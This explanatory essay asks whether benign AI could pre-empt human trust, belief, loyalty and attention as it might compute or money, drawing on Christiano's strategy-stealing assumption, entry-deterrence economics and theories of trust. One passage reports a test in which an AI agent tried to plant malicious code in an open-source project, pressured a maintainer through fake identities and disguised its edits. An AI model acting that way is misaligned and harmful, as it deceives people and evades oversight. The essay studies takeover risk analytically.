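# Why human trust cannot be pre-empted like compute or money

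## What does it mean to take a resource before a hostile AI can?

In the debate about risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pre-emption means taking and keeping a resource so that a later rival cannot use it. The rival here is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. One hope is that by the time such a system appears, benign AI systems will already hold most of the computing power, money and infrastructure it would need to grow. Benign systems act as their users and the public would want, though not flawlessly.

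People are a resource too, because an AI with no body can get a lot done through people who sign leases, install hardware, vote for permissive laws or just follow its advice. The hope of taking resources before a hostile AI can might therefore extend to people's trust, beliefs, loyalty and attention. If most people already rely on an honest assistant, a dishonest one may find nobody left to recruit, or it may still be able to win them over by talking to them.

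### The argument in premises

Written out, the pre-emption argument runs as follows.

1. A misaligned AI that seeks power needs resources it does not start with.
2. Benign AI systems can acquire most of those resources first.
3. Whoever holds the resources can deny them to a latecomer.
4. Therefore a misaligned AI that arrives late will find too little to grow on.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI to pursue resources. It argues that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. The incentives are instrumental because power is useful for achieving a wide range of ends.

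*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes how benign AI systems could acquire resources before hostile ones do. In its scenario, a fictional AI company called Magma releases powerful but safe systems before less cautious developers can match them. Because people see these systems as non-dangerous, the systems spread widely and attract "a lot of resources", and Magma then uses them to work on the next generation so that its lead persists. The paper warns that this might fail and includes a fallback in which governments suppress dangerous AI projects, by force if necessary. Even material resources depend on trust in this scenario, since the safe systems attract them because people believe the systems are safe.

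The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the denial step most directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of replies to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that aligned AI (here, benign AI) can shorten the dangerous period partly by consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. "Free energy" means opportunities that nobody has claimed yet, such as jobs that a machine could do, computers with open security holes, and profitable trades. Christiano was objecting to the idea of a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that ends the danger, and he warned that he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument.

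Some free energy will probably stay unclaimed no matter how many benign systems there are. Few governments would hand nuclear command to an AI they only believe to be safe, and a law-abiding system won't take anything it could only get by breaking the law. A misaligned system would not be limited by the need for permission or by the law.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an earlier source of the argument, Paul Christiano asked whether humans could expect to get 99% of the long-run future if they controlled 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled the other 1%. Jessica Taylor had given a reason to think they could. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good as it is at acquiring influence, there are 100 equal players sharing a fixed total. By symmetry, each player can expect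 1% of the total, so the human groups together can expect 99%.

The argument depends on humans being "as good as the AI", a condition Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later how to use it. Humans need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips could commit everything today. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by adopting one the opponent could have used.

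Money is the clearest example. Christiano observed that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's money-making strategy exactly, except that it keeps the money itself. He thought the same was true of most kinds of resource gathering. He was less sure about manoeuvres that don't gather resources, such as exploiting obscure parliamentary rules in a way that happens to favour one set of values.

Copying differs slightly from pre-emption. In the 99-to-1 story, the AI keeps its 1% but fails to increase it, whereas pre-emption is supposed to make it hard for a newcomer to gain any influence at all. In both ideas, influence is treated as a stock that parties hold in measurable amounts and keep until they spend it.

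Some readers of the 2019 post did not accept even the milder idea. Rohin Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and avoided infighting would probably keep their share, but he was puzzled about how the world would get into that position. In the scenarios he usually worried about, people deploy unaligned systems without having solved alignment, and those systems end up with most of the resources. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum game, while real rivals can threaten to destroy value for everyone. In a poll on the page about whether the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, 18 of the 23 readers who gave a probability put it below 50%, and the median was 28%. These readers were a small, self-selected group, though well informed. Christiano himself thought the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough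 to reason from, provided one watches for the ways it can fail.

### Two failures that run through people

He listed eleven of those ways. He thought the most important was a plain failure to align AI, which would leave humans with no capable system of their own to do the copying. Two others concern persuasion.

"Persuasion as fragility" considers an aligned AI whose goal is whatever Paul wants. An attacker can redirect this AI by changing what Paul wants, without killing him or breaking into the machine, and the AI will faithfully pursue the new aim. A paperclip-maximising system with its goal written inside it doesn't have this weakness. Christiano saw that people could defend themselves by not talking with each other except in extremely controlled environments, but he doubted that they would accept this. People may be fairly content to isolate themselves physically from something frightening,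 but cutting themselves off from other people is a much greater sacrifice.

Another item on his list, that humans also care about other things, makes this reluctance more worrying. Refusing to live under quarantine is one way humans decline to devote everything to winning. If the AI devotes all of its 1% to shaping the future and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the ratio of effort is 1 to 9.9, and the AI has about 9% of the influence.

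"Asymmetric persuasion" doesn't require AI, because people may be easier to persuade of some values than others. Christiano imagined a world in which people embrace a bare ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" more readily than anything complicated and subtle. Those who hold the easy values can then use persuasion as a strategy, and those who hold the difficult ones cannot copy it, because the same effort wins them fewer converts. He ranked this above fragility because it matters before powerful AI exists. He also had mixed feelings about it, because he endorses some of the argument and deliberation by which people change their values. He would not endorse a conversion produced by a brute-force search for whatever words happen to work. Experiments on later persuaders bear on whether true claims have a compensating advantage.

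How soon this becomes a problem depends partly on the order in which AI abilities arrive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion and at research and development at around the same time, and very weakly expected research and development to come more easily. If it does come first, benign systems might have some time to build defences before the best manipulators appear.

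He had a more general reply to all eleven failures. A large coalition of humans does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This seems strong against a system that hoards chips. I think most readers would agree on reflection that it is weaker against one that persuades people, because the majority has to recognise what is going on and remain a majority while the minority tries to change its members' opinions.

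### Mistakes that an obedient AI would respect

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with stressing the asymmetric-persuasion problem, raised a broader objection in the comments. He argued that human users make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. A corrigible AI, which accepts correction and defers to its user, will respect those mistakes and so do worse than a system that optimises directly for its goal, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit them. Dai noted that users might recognise the value of some resources, including reputations, too late. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The human can see the opponent taking better squares but can't stop it without letting a machine that plays only to win choose every move.

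Christiano answered that the AI he has in mind serves what its user would want on reflection, which includes staying in control and acquiring influence for later use. He argued that if the user and the AI both understand that rivals are gathering more useful resources, the AI can do the same. Dai replied that they could understand this in the abstract and still lack a way to do it that keeps the human in charge. The exchange ended without agreement.

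Christiano's concession may matter more here than the disputed point. One of his worries was that people would hand what they own to an unaligned AI because doing so looked sensible at the time. Securing chips and money against theft doesn't prevent this, so pre-empting a hostile AI also depends on the lawful owners not giving those resources away.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the assumption in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk of July 2025, and thought it might well be false in important ways. His list of reasons includes "persuasion asymmetries", which get a single line, the need to protect frail biological humans, and moral constraints, since a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie and cheat where a good agent is not. Moral constraints therefore leave a benign AI with fewer ways to win people's belief. Carlsmith also cautioned against making too much of such lists, because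 anyone looking for failures can choose the rival, and some value system that beats yours in some respect will nearly always exist, whereas a real misaligned AI might have handicaps of its own.

He describes the classic answer to these failures as preventing or constraining the competition, which he found frightening because the means can slide into stagnation or tyranny. Persuasion raises the same worry, because constraining competition for belief requires somebody to decide who may address whom.

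### Four tests for a resource

The word "deny" in the third premise covers several conditions, which the four tests below separate. The tests are this reference's own, and none of the writers above uses them.

1. The resource is rival: one party's use of it leaves less for others. Water from a well is rival. A published proof is not, since any number of people can use it at once.
2. The resource is excludable: its holder can keep others out. A fenced well qualifies and a shoal in the open sea does not, although the fish are as rival as the water.
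3. The resource stays in the holder's hands at bearable upkeep, which is the continuing effort or spending that keeping it requires. Armies have taken plenty of provinces that their treasuries could not afford to garrison.
4. The holder, and not some third party, decides when the resource changes hands. An elected office is rival, its occupant can keep others out of it, and running it is affordable. The voters still decide who has it next.

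A resource has to pass all four tests to be taken pre-emptively, because a latecomer can still get it if it fails any one of them. Most goods pass only to some degree, and how firmly compute, money and infrastructure can be held depends on how fully they pass.

For the human goods, we examine prior occupation, which means that one party already has a person's belief, trust, loyalty or attention when another arrives. Trust is a willingness to rely on a particular party for a particular matter without checking. Loyalty is a standing preference for one party that survives some better offers from others. Attention is the limited time and thought a person can give to messages, and it renews each day. An hour of attention looks rival in a way that trust does not, since a person can trust two doctors.

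Several mechanisms can strengthen or undermine prior occupation. Decay, the shrinking of a persuasive or protective effect over time, means the occupier must do more to maintain its position. A switching cost, the money, effort or habit a person loses by moving from one party to another, discourages them from leaving, but they can still choose to. A newcomer can sometimes use trust it never won, by impersonating a party the target already trusts or by using a hijacked channel, a genuine and trusted system made to carry an outsider's message.

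### What a person believes and how far a person can be moved

This all depends on the difference between present belief, which is what a person thinks now, and persuadability, which is the person's capacity to be swayed by a new message or source. An early persuader clearly changes present belief, but it is much less clear that it changes persuadability.

A toy model shows how much depends on this. Let *b* be a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that some hostile system is dangerous. Let *m* be the level of confidence that a message argues for, and let *k*, also between 0 and 1, be persuadability. Each message moves the person part of the way:

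new *b* = *b* + *k*(*m* − *b*)

Suppose *k* = 0.3, and a benign AI has raised one person's confidence to 1, while a second person, whom it never reached, is at 0.5. The hostile system now sends both of them messages with *m* = 0, each of which multiplies their confidence by 0.7. After five messages, the first person is at about 0.17 and the second at about 0.08, so the gap between them has shrunk from 0.5 to less than 0.1. Because of the benign AI's early work, the hostile system needs about two extra messages to bring the first person down to the same level as the second.

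In real people, *k* varies with the topic, the source and perhaps how long they have held a view. This variation gives the pre-emption argument its best chance. If early contact with a benign AI lowers *k* for hostile sources, reaching people first gives them lasting protection and not just a short delay. Inoculation is a deliberate attempt to do this. It exposes people to a warning and a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they resist the argument later. The reduction in *k* would have to be selective, because a person whose *k* is near zero for every source is safe from the hostile system but also cannot learn that the benign one has made a mistake.

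## How firmly can compute, money and infrastructure be held?

Pre-emption is most plausible for resources that an owner can keep others from using. Two AI systems can't both use the whole of one chip at once, a dollar in one account can't also be in another, and a power company can refuse a customer. These goods are all rival, and their holders can mostly exclude others, so they do well on the first two of the four tests. They do worse on upkeep and on who decides when the resource changes hands.

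Computing power is easier to keep from others when much of it is in a few sites that can be guarded. In September 2026, *AI data centers*, an explorer from the research organisation Epoch AI, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Chips that leave such a site are less useful on their own. According to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP, a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the firms that have these are largely the ones that would be selling.

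A discrepancy in trade records suggests that determined buyers can get around even a government's controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can't prove what was shipped.

Money is easy to guard, but it does nothing until its holder spends it, and then somebody else has it. A coalition of benign AI systems could hold most of the world's savings and still be unable to stop a newcomer from earning wages.

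### When holding a resource keeps a newcomer out

Economists have studied commercial pre-emption, in which an established firm tries to make a market unattractive before a rival arrives. The standard model comes from Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). In it, the established firm builds capacity first, the newcomer sees that capacity and decides whether to enter, and then both choose how much to produce.

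Suppose, for example, that the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 30 for capacity and 10 to produce. If neither firm builds ahead, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. The newcomer enters because it still gains 200 after paying a one-off entry cost of 200.

Now suppose the established firm builds capacity for 40 units in advance, with no way to get the money back. Each of those units costs it only 10 more to produce, so it will want to make all 40 even if a rival enters. The newcomer's best response is to sell 10 units. The price falls to 50 and the newcomer earns 100, which doesn't cover the entry cost, so it stays out.

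Building capacity for 60 units would add no deterrence, because a potential rival can work out that the established firm would leave a third of it idle once the rival entered. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that this result depended on an equilibrium that was not "subgame-perfect", meaning that it included threats the firm would have no reason to carry out after a rival entered.

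Deterrence therefore requires an investment that the holder can't reverse, a newcomer who can see it, and a substantial cost of entry. If entry cost 50 in the example, the newcomer would enter no matter what the established firm built. This matters for compute because a newcomer can rent chips by the hour and avoid most of the cost of building a data centre. A more basic problem with applying the model to AI risk is that Dixit's newcomer stays out to avoid losing money, and that reason doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that steals computing time or doesn't care about profit.

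Upkeep can even shift the advantage from the established firm to the newcomer. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Gary Ramey considers fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down. A newcomer that commits to a large capacity can then drive the established firm out of the market, and the established firm typically has to build less at the start to prevent this. The higher these avoidable costs, the greater the newcomer's relative advantage. A data centre's staff and maintenance are plausibly costs of this kind.

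Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described another form of pre-emption in 1982, in which a monopolist patents a substitute for its own product before a rival can. Suppose the monopoly is worth 100, but competition would leave each firm with 40 if a rival patented the substitute. The patent is worth 40 to the rival, but the monopolist would lose 60 without it, so the monopolist will outbid the rival and may then leave the patent unused. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Stephen Salant summarised the implication that a monopolist can have reason to outspend rivals who are better at research.

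This works only if higher spending reliably wins the race. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, noted that in deterministic models such as Gilbert and Newbery's, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to pre-empt a rival. In other models, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of a discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and pre-emption is impossible.

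The monopolist also has to value the prize more than the newcomer does, and it needs courts to enforce the patent. I think both conditions are doubtful with a hostile AI. A system that wants the entire future may value a foothold more than any company values its market share, and courts can't stop people from trusting someone new.

### Compute as a share of a growing total

Suppose benign developers hold 80 of the world's 100 units of compute and then stop buying. If total compute doubles each year, they have 80 of 200 units after one year, which is 40%, and 80 of 400 after two years, which is 20%. Nobody has taken a single chip from them. More generally, if the total grows by a factor *g* each year, an initial share *s* falls after *t* years to:

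*s* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

The amount of compute outside the developers' control matters more for pre-emption than their share of the total. It rises from 20 units to 120 in the first year, so a newcomer has six times as much to rent, buy or steal. To keep their 80%, the developers would have to buy 80 of the 100 units added in the first year and 160 of the 200 in the second.

Actual growth has been faster than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, chip makers had sold computing power equal to roughly 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch uses as its unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock was growing 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the developers who stopped buying would hold about 31% of it after one year and 12% after two.

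Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures describe sales, not the accumulated stock, but they give little reason to expect the dilution to stop soon.

Wear reduces the developers' share less than dilution does. A Meta study cited in Gulf News's *AI's $400-billion problem* found an annual failure rate of 9% among AI processors. If 9% of the developers' 80 units failed in the first year, their share would be about 36% instead of 40%. Epoch AI also treats depreciation as negligible in its estimates because compute is growing much faster than it wears out.

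How long a chip stays useful is a separate question, and the answers vary widely:

- Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave five to six years for his company's chips, servers and networking gear, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argued for one to three years, because better chips arrive so quickly.
- Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for training the largest models. Among five modern designs, the median time from release to last such use was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.
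- Fortune (2025) reported analysts' observation that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a chip can be too old to train a leading model but still good enough to run one. The analysts in the Fortune report noted that a larger number of older chips can often replace newer ones for running models. Long-lived chips complicate pre-emption. They reduce the holder's upkeep, but old chips that a careful holder might sell or stop guarding could still run copies of a hostile system.

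A holder who keeps paying can keep its position. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share rose while the market was multiplying every year, which is the best evidence that material resources can be pre-empted. But Epoch's essay on the frontier labs put total spending on AI chips and data centres near $1 trillion a year in 2026, and found that it was consuming most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

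The five owners' 71% share of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves about 5.8 million for others, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were probably using at the time. A newcomer can have enough compute to be dangerous without matching the five owners.

Owners also let others use what they own. In 2026 xAI, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The site has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. The rent, which also covers part of a second site, is as much as $15 billion a year. This ordinary, voluntary deal shows that a company can own compute, guard it well, and still let a rival use it if the offer is good enough.

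### Guarded resources that people released

Christiano's worry that owners would hand over resources for reasons that looked sensible has precedents in ordinary crime. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call and was reassured because the other participants, who Hong Kong police later said were all fake, looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million).

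A far larger theft took place in February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit required several people to approve any transfer from the wallet, but the thieves had tampered with the third-party software that displayed transactions. The approvers saw a routine transfer and authorised one that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Requiring several approvals gave little protection because all the approvers relied on the same false display.

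Both of those attacks exploited trust that somebody else had earned, but the attacker who targeted XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems, earned it first. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control, which he did. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it partly by luck while looking into slow logins, before most systems had installed it.

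An AI agent has since tried something similar without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which AISI gave AI agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's human maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

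The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Of 122 runs across seven models, ten included actions outside the permitted scope. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and found no resulting real-world harm.

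One refusal is encouraging but is little evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed, particularly as successful deceptions are harder to discover than failed ones. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. As far as the report describes, the maintainer was protected by being suspicious of a particular piece of code. Prior loyalty to a benign AI doesn't seem to have played any part.

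### How different trust is

Material resources and trust therefore differ partly in degree. Owners must keep buying compute, they rent it to competitors, and thieves and smugglers get some of it. But an owner can count its compute, usually discover a theft, and raise its share by spending more. Someone trying to hold a population's trust has no comparable inventory, and may not know they have lost a person's trust until that person acts.

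The two kinds of resource are also connected, because people control access to the material ones. Suppose 200 people can each release something important on their own, and each has a 1% chance of giving in to a determined attacker. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold out is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, so an attacker who tries everyone has about an 87% chance of getting through.

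Real decisions aren't independent. A person who spots an attempt can warn the rest, which improves the odds, but people who rely on the same compromised software can all be fooled at once, as happened at Bybit. Rules that limit what one person can release would help too. Without them, a hostile system that wins over 1% of the guards may get everything those guards can unlock, whereas in Christiano's 99-to-1 story influence stays in proportion to resources.

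## Are trust, belief, loyalty and attention things that one party can occupy?

If a benign AI had reached all 200 of those guards years before the attacker did, how much that helped would depend on whether it had won their trust, belief, loyalty or attention. The four tests give different results for each of these, but none is much like a chip, which one party can occupy.

### Trust in one party leaves room for another

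The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C. Parents who trust a babysitter with their child can trust a surgeon with their health and a plumber with their pipes without trusting the babysitter any less. A person can also trust several parties with the same thing, as when a patient gets a second opinion. Some jobs can go to only one party, such as leading an operation, but a patient can still trust more than one surgeon to do it. A benign AI that has a person's trust therefore doesn't prevent a newcomer from gaining it too.

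A party that has won someone's trust can't stop others from winning it too. Baier observed that people extend a little trust to complete strangers when they ask the way in a foreign city or fall asleep on a train. So a newcomer starts with some trust, at least in small matters, and can build on it, as Jia Tan did by contributing useful code for two years.

Baier thought that whoever already has trust has an advantage, because trust is much easier to maintain than to start, but also that it is "never hard to destroy". If she is right, a hostile AI might do better to ruin people's trust in the benign system than to try to win that trust for itself. People who trusted nobody would make poor recruits for the hostile AI, but they would also no longer listen to the benign system's warnings.

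Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance because trust depends on the other party's good will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him, so they would have felt disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day. Whether an AI system has any good will is open to dispute, but the pre-emption argument doesn't need to settle this, because a person who relies on a system out of habit can do just as much for it as one who thinks it means well.

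The test of who decides on a transfer gives a slightly odd result for trust, because the holder doesn't decide and the person who trusts doesn't exactly decide either. Her trust follows what she has seen and heard. Baier argued that most of us can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, because either we trust the speaker already or we need some cause. A customer can sign a five-year contract with an AI company, but she can't sign one to go on trusting its product for five years, so the company can't buy lasting trust from her.

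The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest" in a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. On his account, one person trusts another because she thinks the other values their continuing relationship and so has a selfish reason to take her interests into account. A newcomer can therefore look as trustworthy as an incumbent, because a system with no users has good reason to seek them. A misaligned AI would value the relationship only until it achieved its goals, so anyone who knew this about it would have good reason to distrust it.

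Hardin's account also casts doubt on the idea that a party can hold trust. If a self-interested provider's users could never leave, it could neglect them and still keep the relationship, so its wish to keep them would no longer be a reason to trust it. A benign AI may have better motives than that wish, but users who couldn't leave would find it harder to tell whether it did.

### Trust that grows with use

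Upkeep works differently for trust because using trust can increase it. In *Against Parsimony* (1984), the economist Albert Hirschman described "moral resources" such as benevolence and civic spirit, which grow with use and shrink without it, but he expected them to run short again if a society relied on them too heavily. Diego Gambetta applied the idea to trust in "Can We Trust Trust?", the closing chapter of *Trust* (1988), a collection he edited.

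A computer chip can be stored for years, but if Hirschman and Gambetta are right, trust shrinks when it isn't used. A party that wants to keep people's trust has to keep asking them to rely on it in matters where they can see whether it did well. Each of those occasions is also a chance to fail. Suppose a person consults a benign AI ten times a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of a mistake that she notices. The chance that she notices at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>3650</sup>, or about 97%.

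Trust has to survive such mistakes if it is to last. Baier thought it could if the person who trusts has some tact and is willing to forgive, particularly when the other party has a lot of discretion. She also recognized that what looks like a forgivable error may be well-disguised abuse, and that a surgeon or plumber who hides abuse keeps the person's trust and can do more harm. If people already trust a hostile system, their willingness to forgive therefore helps it keep that trust just as much as it would help a benign one.

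*Varieties of Trust* (Uslaner, 2005) separates ordinary "strategic trust" from a "moralistic trust" that doesn't come from experience. On this account, people learn moralistic trust early in life, and it stays largely stable. That stability is little help to an AI that arrives early, because moralistic trust isn't directed at any particular party, so a person who has it extends it to later arrivals too. Even if trust does depend on use, an early AI may not be the only one to benefit, since years with a helpful AI could make a person readier to trust the next one.

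### What a belief shuts out

So far, belief passes the test of rivalry, because confidence in a claim limits confidence in its opposite. A person who is 90% sure that a bridge is safe can be at most 10% sure that it isn't, and anyone who makes her more confident that it's unsafe makes her less confident that it's safe by the same amount.

But contradictory beliefs compete in a way that the parties promoting them don't. Ten advisers can all support the same belief without displacing each other, and a hostile AI can leave an existing belief in place and add a compatible one. Suppose a benign AI has convinced a technician never to give an unverified system access to her servers. A hostile AI doesn't need to argue against that rule if it can persuade her that someone has already verified the system asking for access. Likewise, the Arup employee presumably believed throughout that fraudsters shouldn't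 have the firm's money.

This limits what a benign AI could achieve by teaching people in advance. Even if it convinced nearly everyone that hostile AI systems exist and lie, people would still have to work out which systems are hostile. A newcomer only has to persuade people, one at a time, that it isn't hostile.

Some beliefs take almost no effort to maintain. Nobody has to remind an adult that stoves burn, because everyday experience confirms it. But the party that taught a belief can't keep out evidence that might change it, or stop the person who holds it from reconsidering it alone.

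### Loyalty and better offers

Loyalty is rival only where a person has to make a single choice. Most football fans have one club, and a voter with one vote can't give it to two parties. But a person can be loyal to a family, an employer and a country for decades, until two of them make conflicting demands and she has to choose.

When a person chooses between assistants, loyalty works like a margin that a newcomer has to beat. Suppose she values what her present assistant does for her at 10, and her loyalty adds 3. An honest newcomer worth 12 would serve her better, but she stays because 12 is less than 13. A dishonest newcomer can promise 20 just as easily. If she thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being true, and that a false one is worth nothing, its expected value is 10 and she stays. At a 70% chance, its expected value is 14 and she leaves.

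This kind of loyalty is better at stopping a user from switching to an assistant that honestly promises a modest improvement than to one that lies extravagantly. Disbelief is her main protection against the lies, and it doesn't require loyalty to anyone. Requiring a larger improvement before she switches would help, but it would also keep her with an assistant that had become much worse than the alternatives.

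The holder can't stop her from leaving once an offer beats the margin. Switching costs may still keep her there, but staying for that reason is hardly loyalty.

### An hour of attention

Of the four, attention is the most like compute. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce, much as multiplying rabbits make lettuce scarce. In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and he suggested to friends that they work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

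Attention is more rivalrous than trust, belief or loyalty. Simon wrote in *Motivational and Emotional Controls* (1967) that a person can attend to only a few "chunks", or familiar units, at once. An hour spent absorbed in one assistant is therefore unavailable to another.

One party can hold a person's attention without fully excluding others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1953 experiment in which the psychologist Colin Cherry played people two streams of speech through headphones and asked them to repeat only one. People are good at following one voice among many. But they typically notice at once when someone behind them says their name, according to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Attention*.

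A newcomer may even get a hearing because it is unfamiliar. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) lists the series of operations into which the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who discussed Simon's talk with him, broke attention down. The first is a loose recognition of what deserves notice, such as strangers and things that don't fit.

The bigger problem for anyone who wants to hold attention is that they have to win it again every day. Suppose a benign AI gets four of a person's sixteen waking hours today. Tomorrow she has another sixteen, and the AI has no claim on any of them. A company that bought a data centre last year still has most of that computing power, but nobody can store an hour of someone else's attention. Habit can make the next day's hours easier to win, but it doesn't guarantee them.

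A benign AI could exclude others more effectively by filtering their messages. Simon argued that a system relieves the rest of an organisation only if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks". An assistant that read all of a person's mail and showed her a tenth of it could keep many hostile messages from her, although she could switch it off or use the phone instead. Simon also had a simpler defence, a rule from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Waiting until the next day gives people time to find the flaw in a fast talker's argument, whether or not anyone benign has reached them first.

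| | Rival? | Excludable? | Upkeep | Who decides on a transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No | Hardly | Regular use, with few visible failures | The person, though not at will |
| Belief | Only with its contradictories | Hardly | Sometimes almost none | The person, as evidence and arguments arrive |
| Loyalty | Only where she must make one choice | Against slightly better offers | Staying within the margin | The person |
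| Attention | Yes, within the hour | Partly, through filters | Winning it again every day | The person, and sometimes whoever says her name |

### Who has the trust

The most important difference between trust and compute or money is where each is held. A chip sits in its owner's building. A bank balance is only an entry in the bank's records, but the bank can't lawfully give the money to someone else because it prefers them. Trust is in the mind of the person who gives it. Saying that an AI system holds a million people's trust is a prediction about what those people will do, and any of them can change their mind without the system's consent.

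Guarding someone's trust therefore means doing something to that person. A benign AI can keep deserving her trust and warn her about others, but she can still listen to a newcomer. Only controlling whom she hears would keep newcomers out. Making her trust permanent would probably also be bad for her. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues argue in *Trust as a personal resource* that trust is most successful as a conditional strategy. She can't make her trust conditional if she is unable to withdraw it.

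### A person with only one source

The hardest case for this view is someone who gives nearly all their waking hours to one source. A widower who lives alone might talk to an AI companion from breakfast to bedtime. It reads him the news, answers his phone and advises him about his money. The companion seems to occupy him almost as fully as a company occupies a warehouse.

One party can come close to occupying a person's trust. Baier wrote that a young child depends totally on its parents' good will and keeps trusting them until they unmistakably betray it, though the child soon learns that they are not invulnerable. Adults can end up in closed groups, and *The Topology of Communities of Trust* warns that communities of trust can become walled off from the people around them.

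The pre-emption argument is right that a newcomer may be unable to reach the widower. If the companion answers every call, a hostile AI has no way to speak to him. But the companion has then pre-empted access to him rather than his trust, which matters only when somebody gets through. If the companion takes up 95% of a sixteen-hour day, the remaining 48 minutes are long enough for a fraudulent phone call. The hours with the companion may have made him wary of strangers or left him out of practice at judging them.

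The companion would need to control his door and his phone to close off the last 48 minutes, and control is different from trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) reports Hardin's example of this difference, in which someone who holds a gun to your head can be so certain of your interests that trust becomes irrelevant. A captor could keep a hostile AI away from his captive for as long as the locks held. But a system that did this to people would hardly count as benign, and Christiano doubted that people would accept being isolated from each other for their own protection.

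Confinement also leaves the widower with nobody to correct his companion. Deutsch argued that organisations need some redundancy so that no single bottleneck can eliminate important information. The companion is such a bottleneck, and an attacker who took it over would immediately have fifteen hours a day with him.

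## When does the first persuader keep the audience in formal models?

Few people live as the widower does, so a newcomer will usually get a hearing. How much it then influences the listener depends on how the first persuader has changed them. In the updating rule new *b* = *b* + *k*(*m* − *b*), the first persuader pre-empts later ones only if early contact lowers *k*, the listener's persuadability. Statisticians, marketing scholars, network scientists and economists have built models in which something like *k* follows from other assumptions, and in a few of them an early lead lasts forever.

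### A listener who weighs evidence

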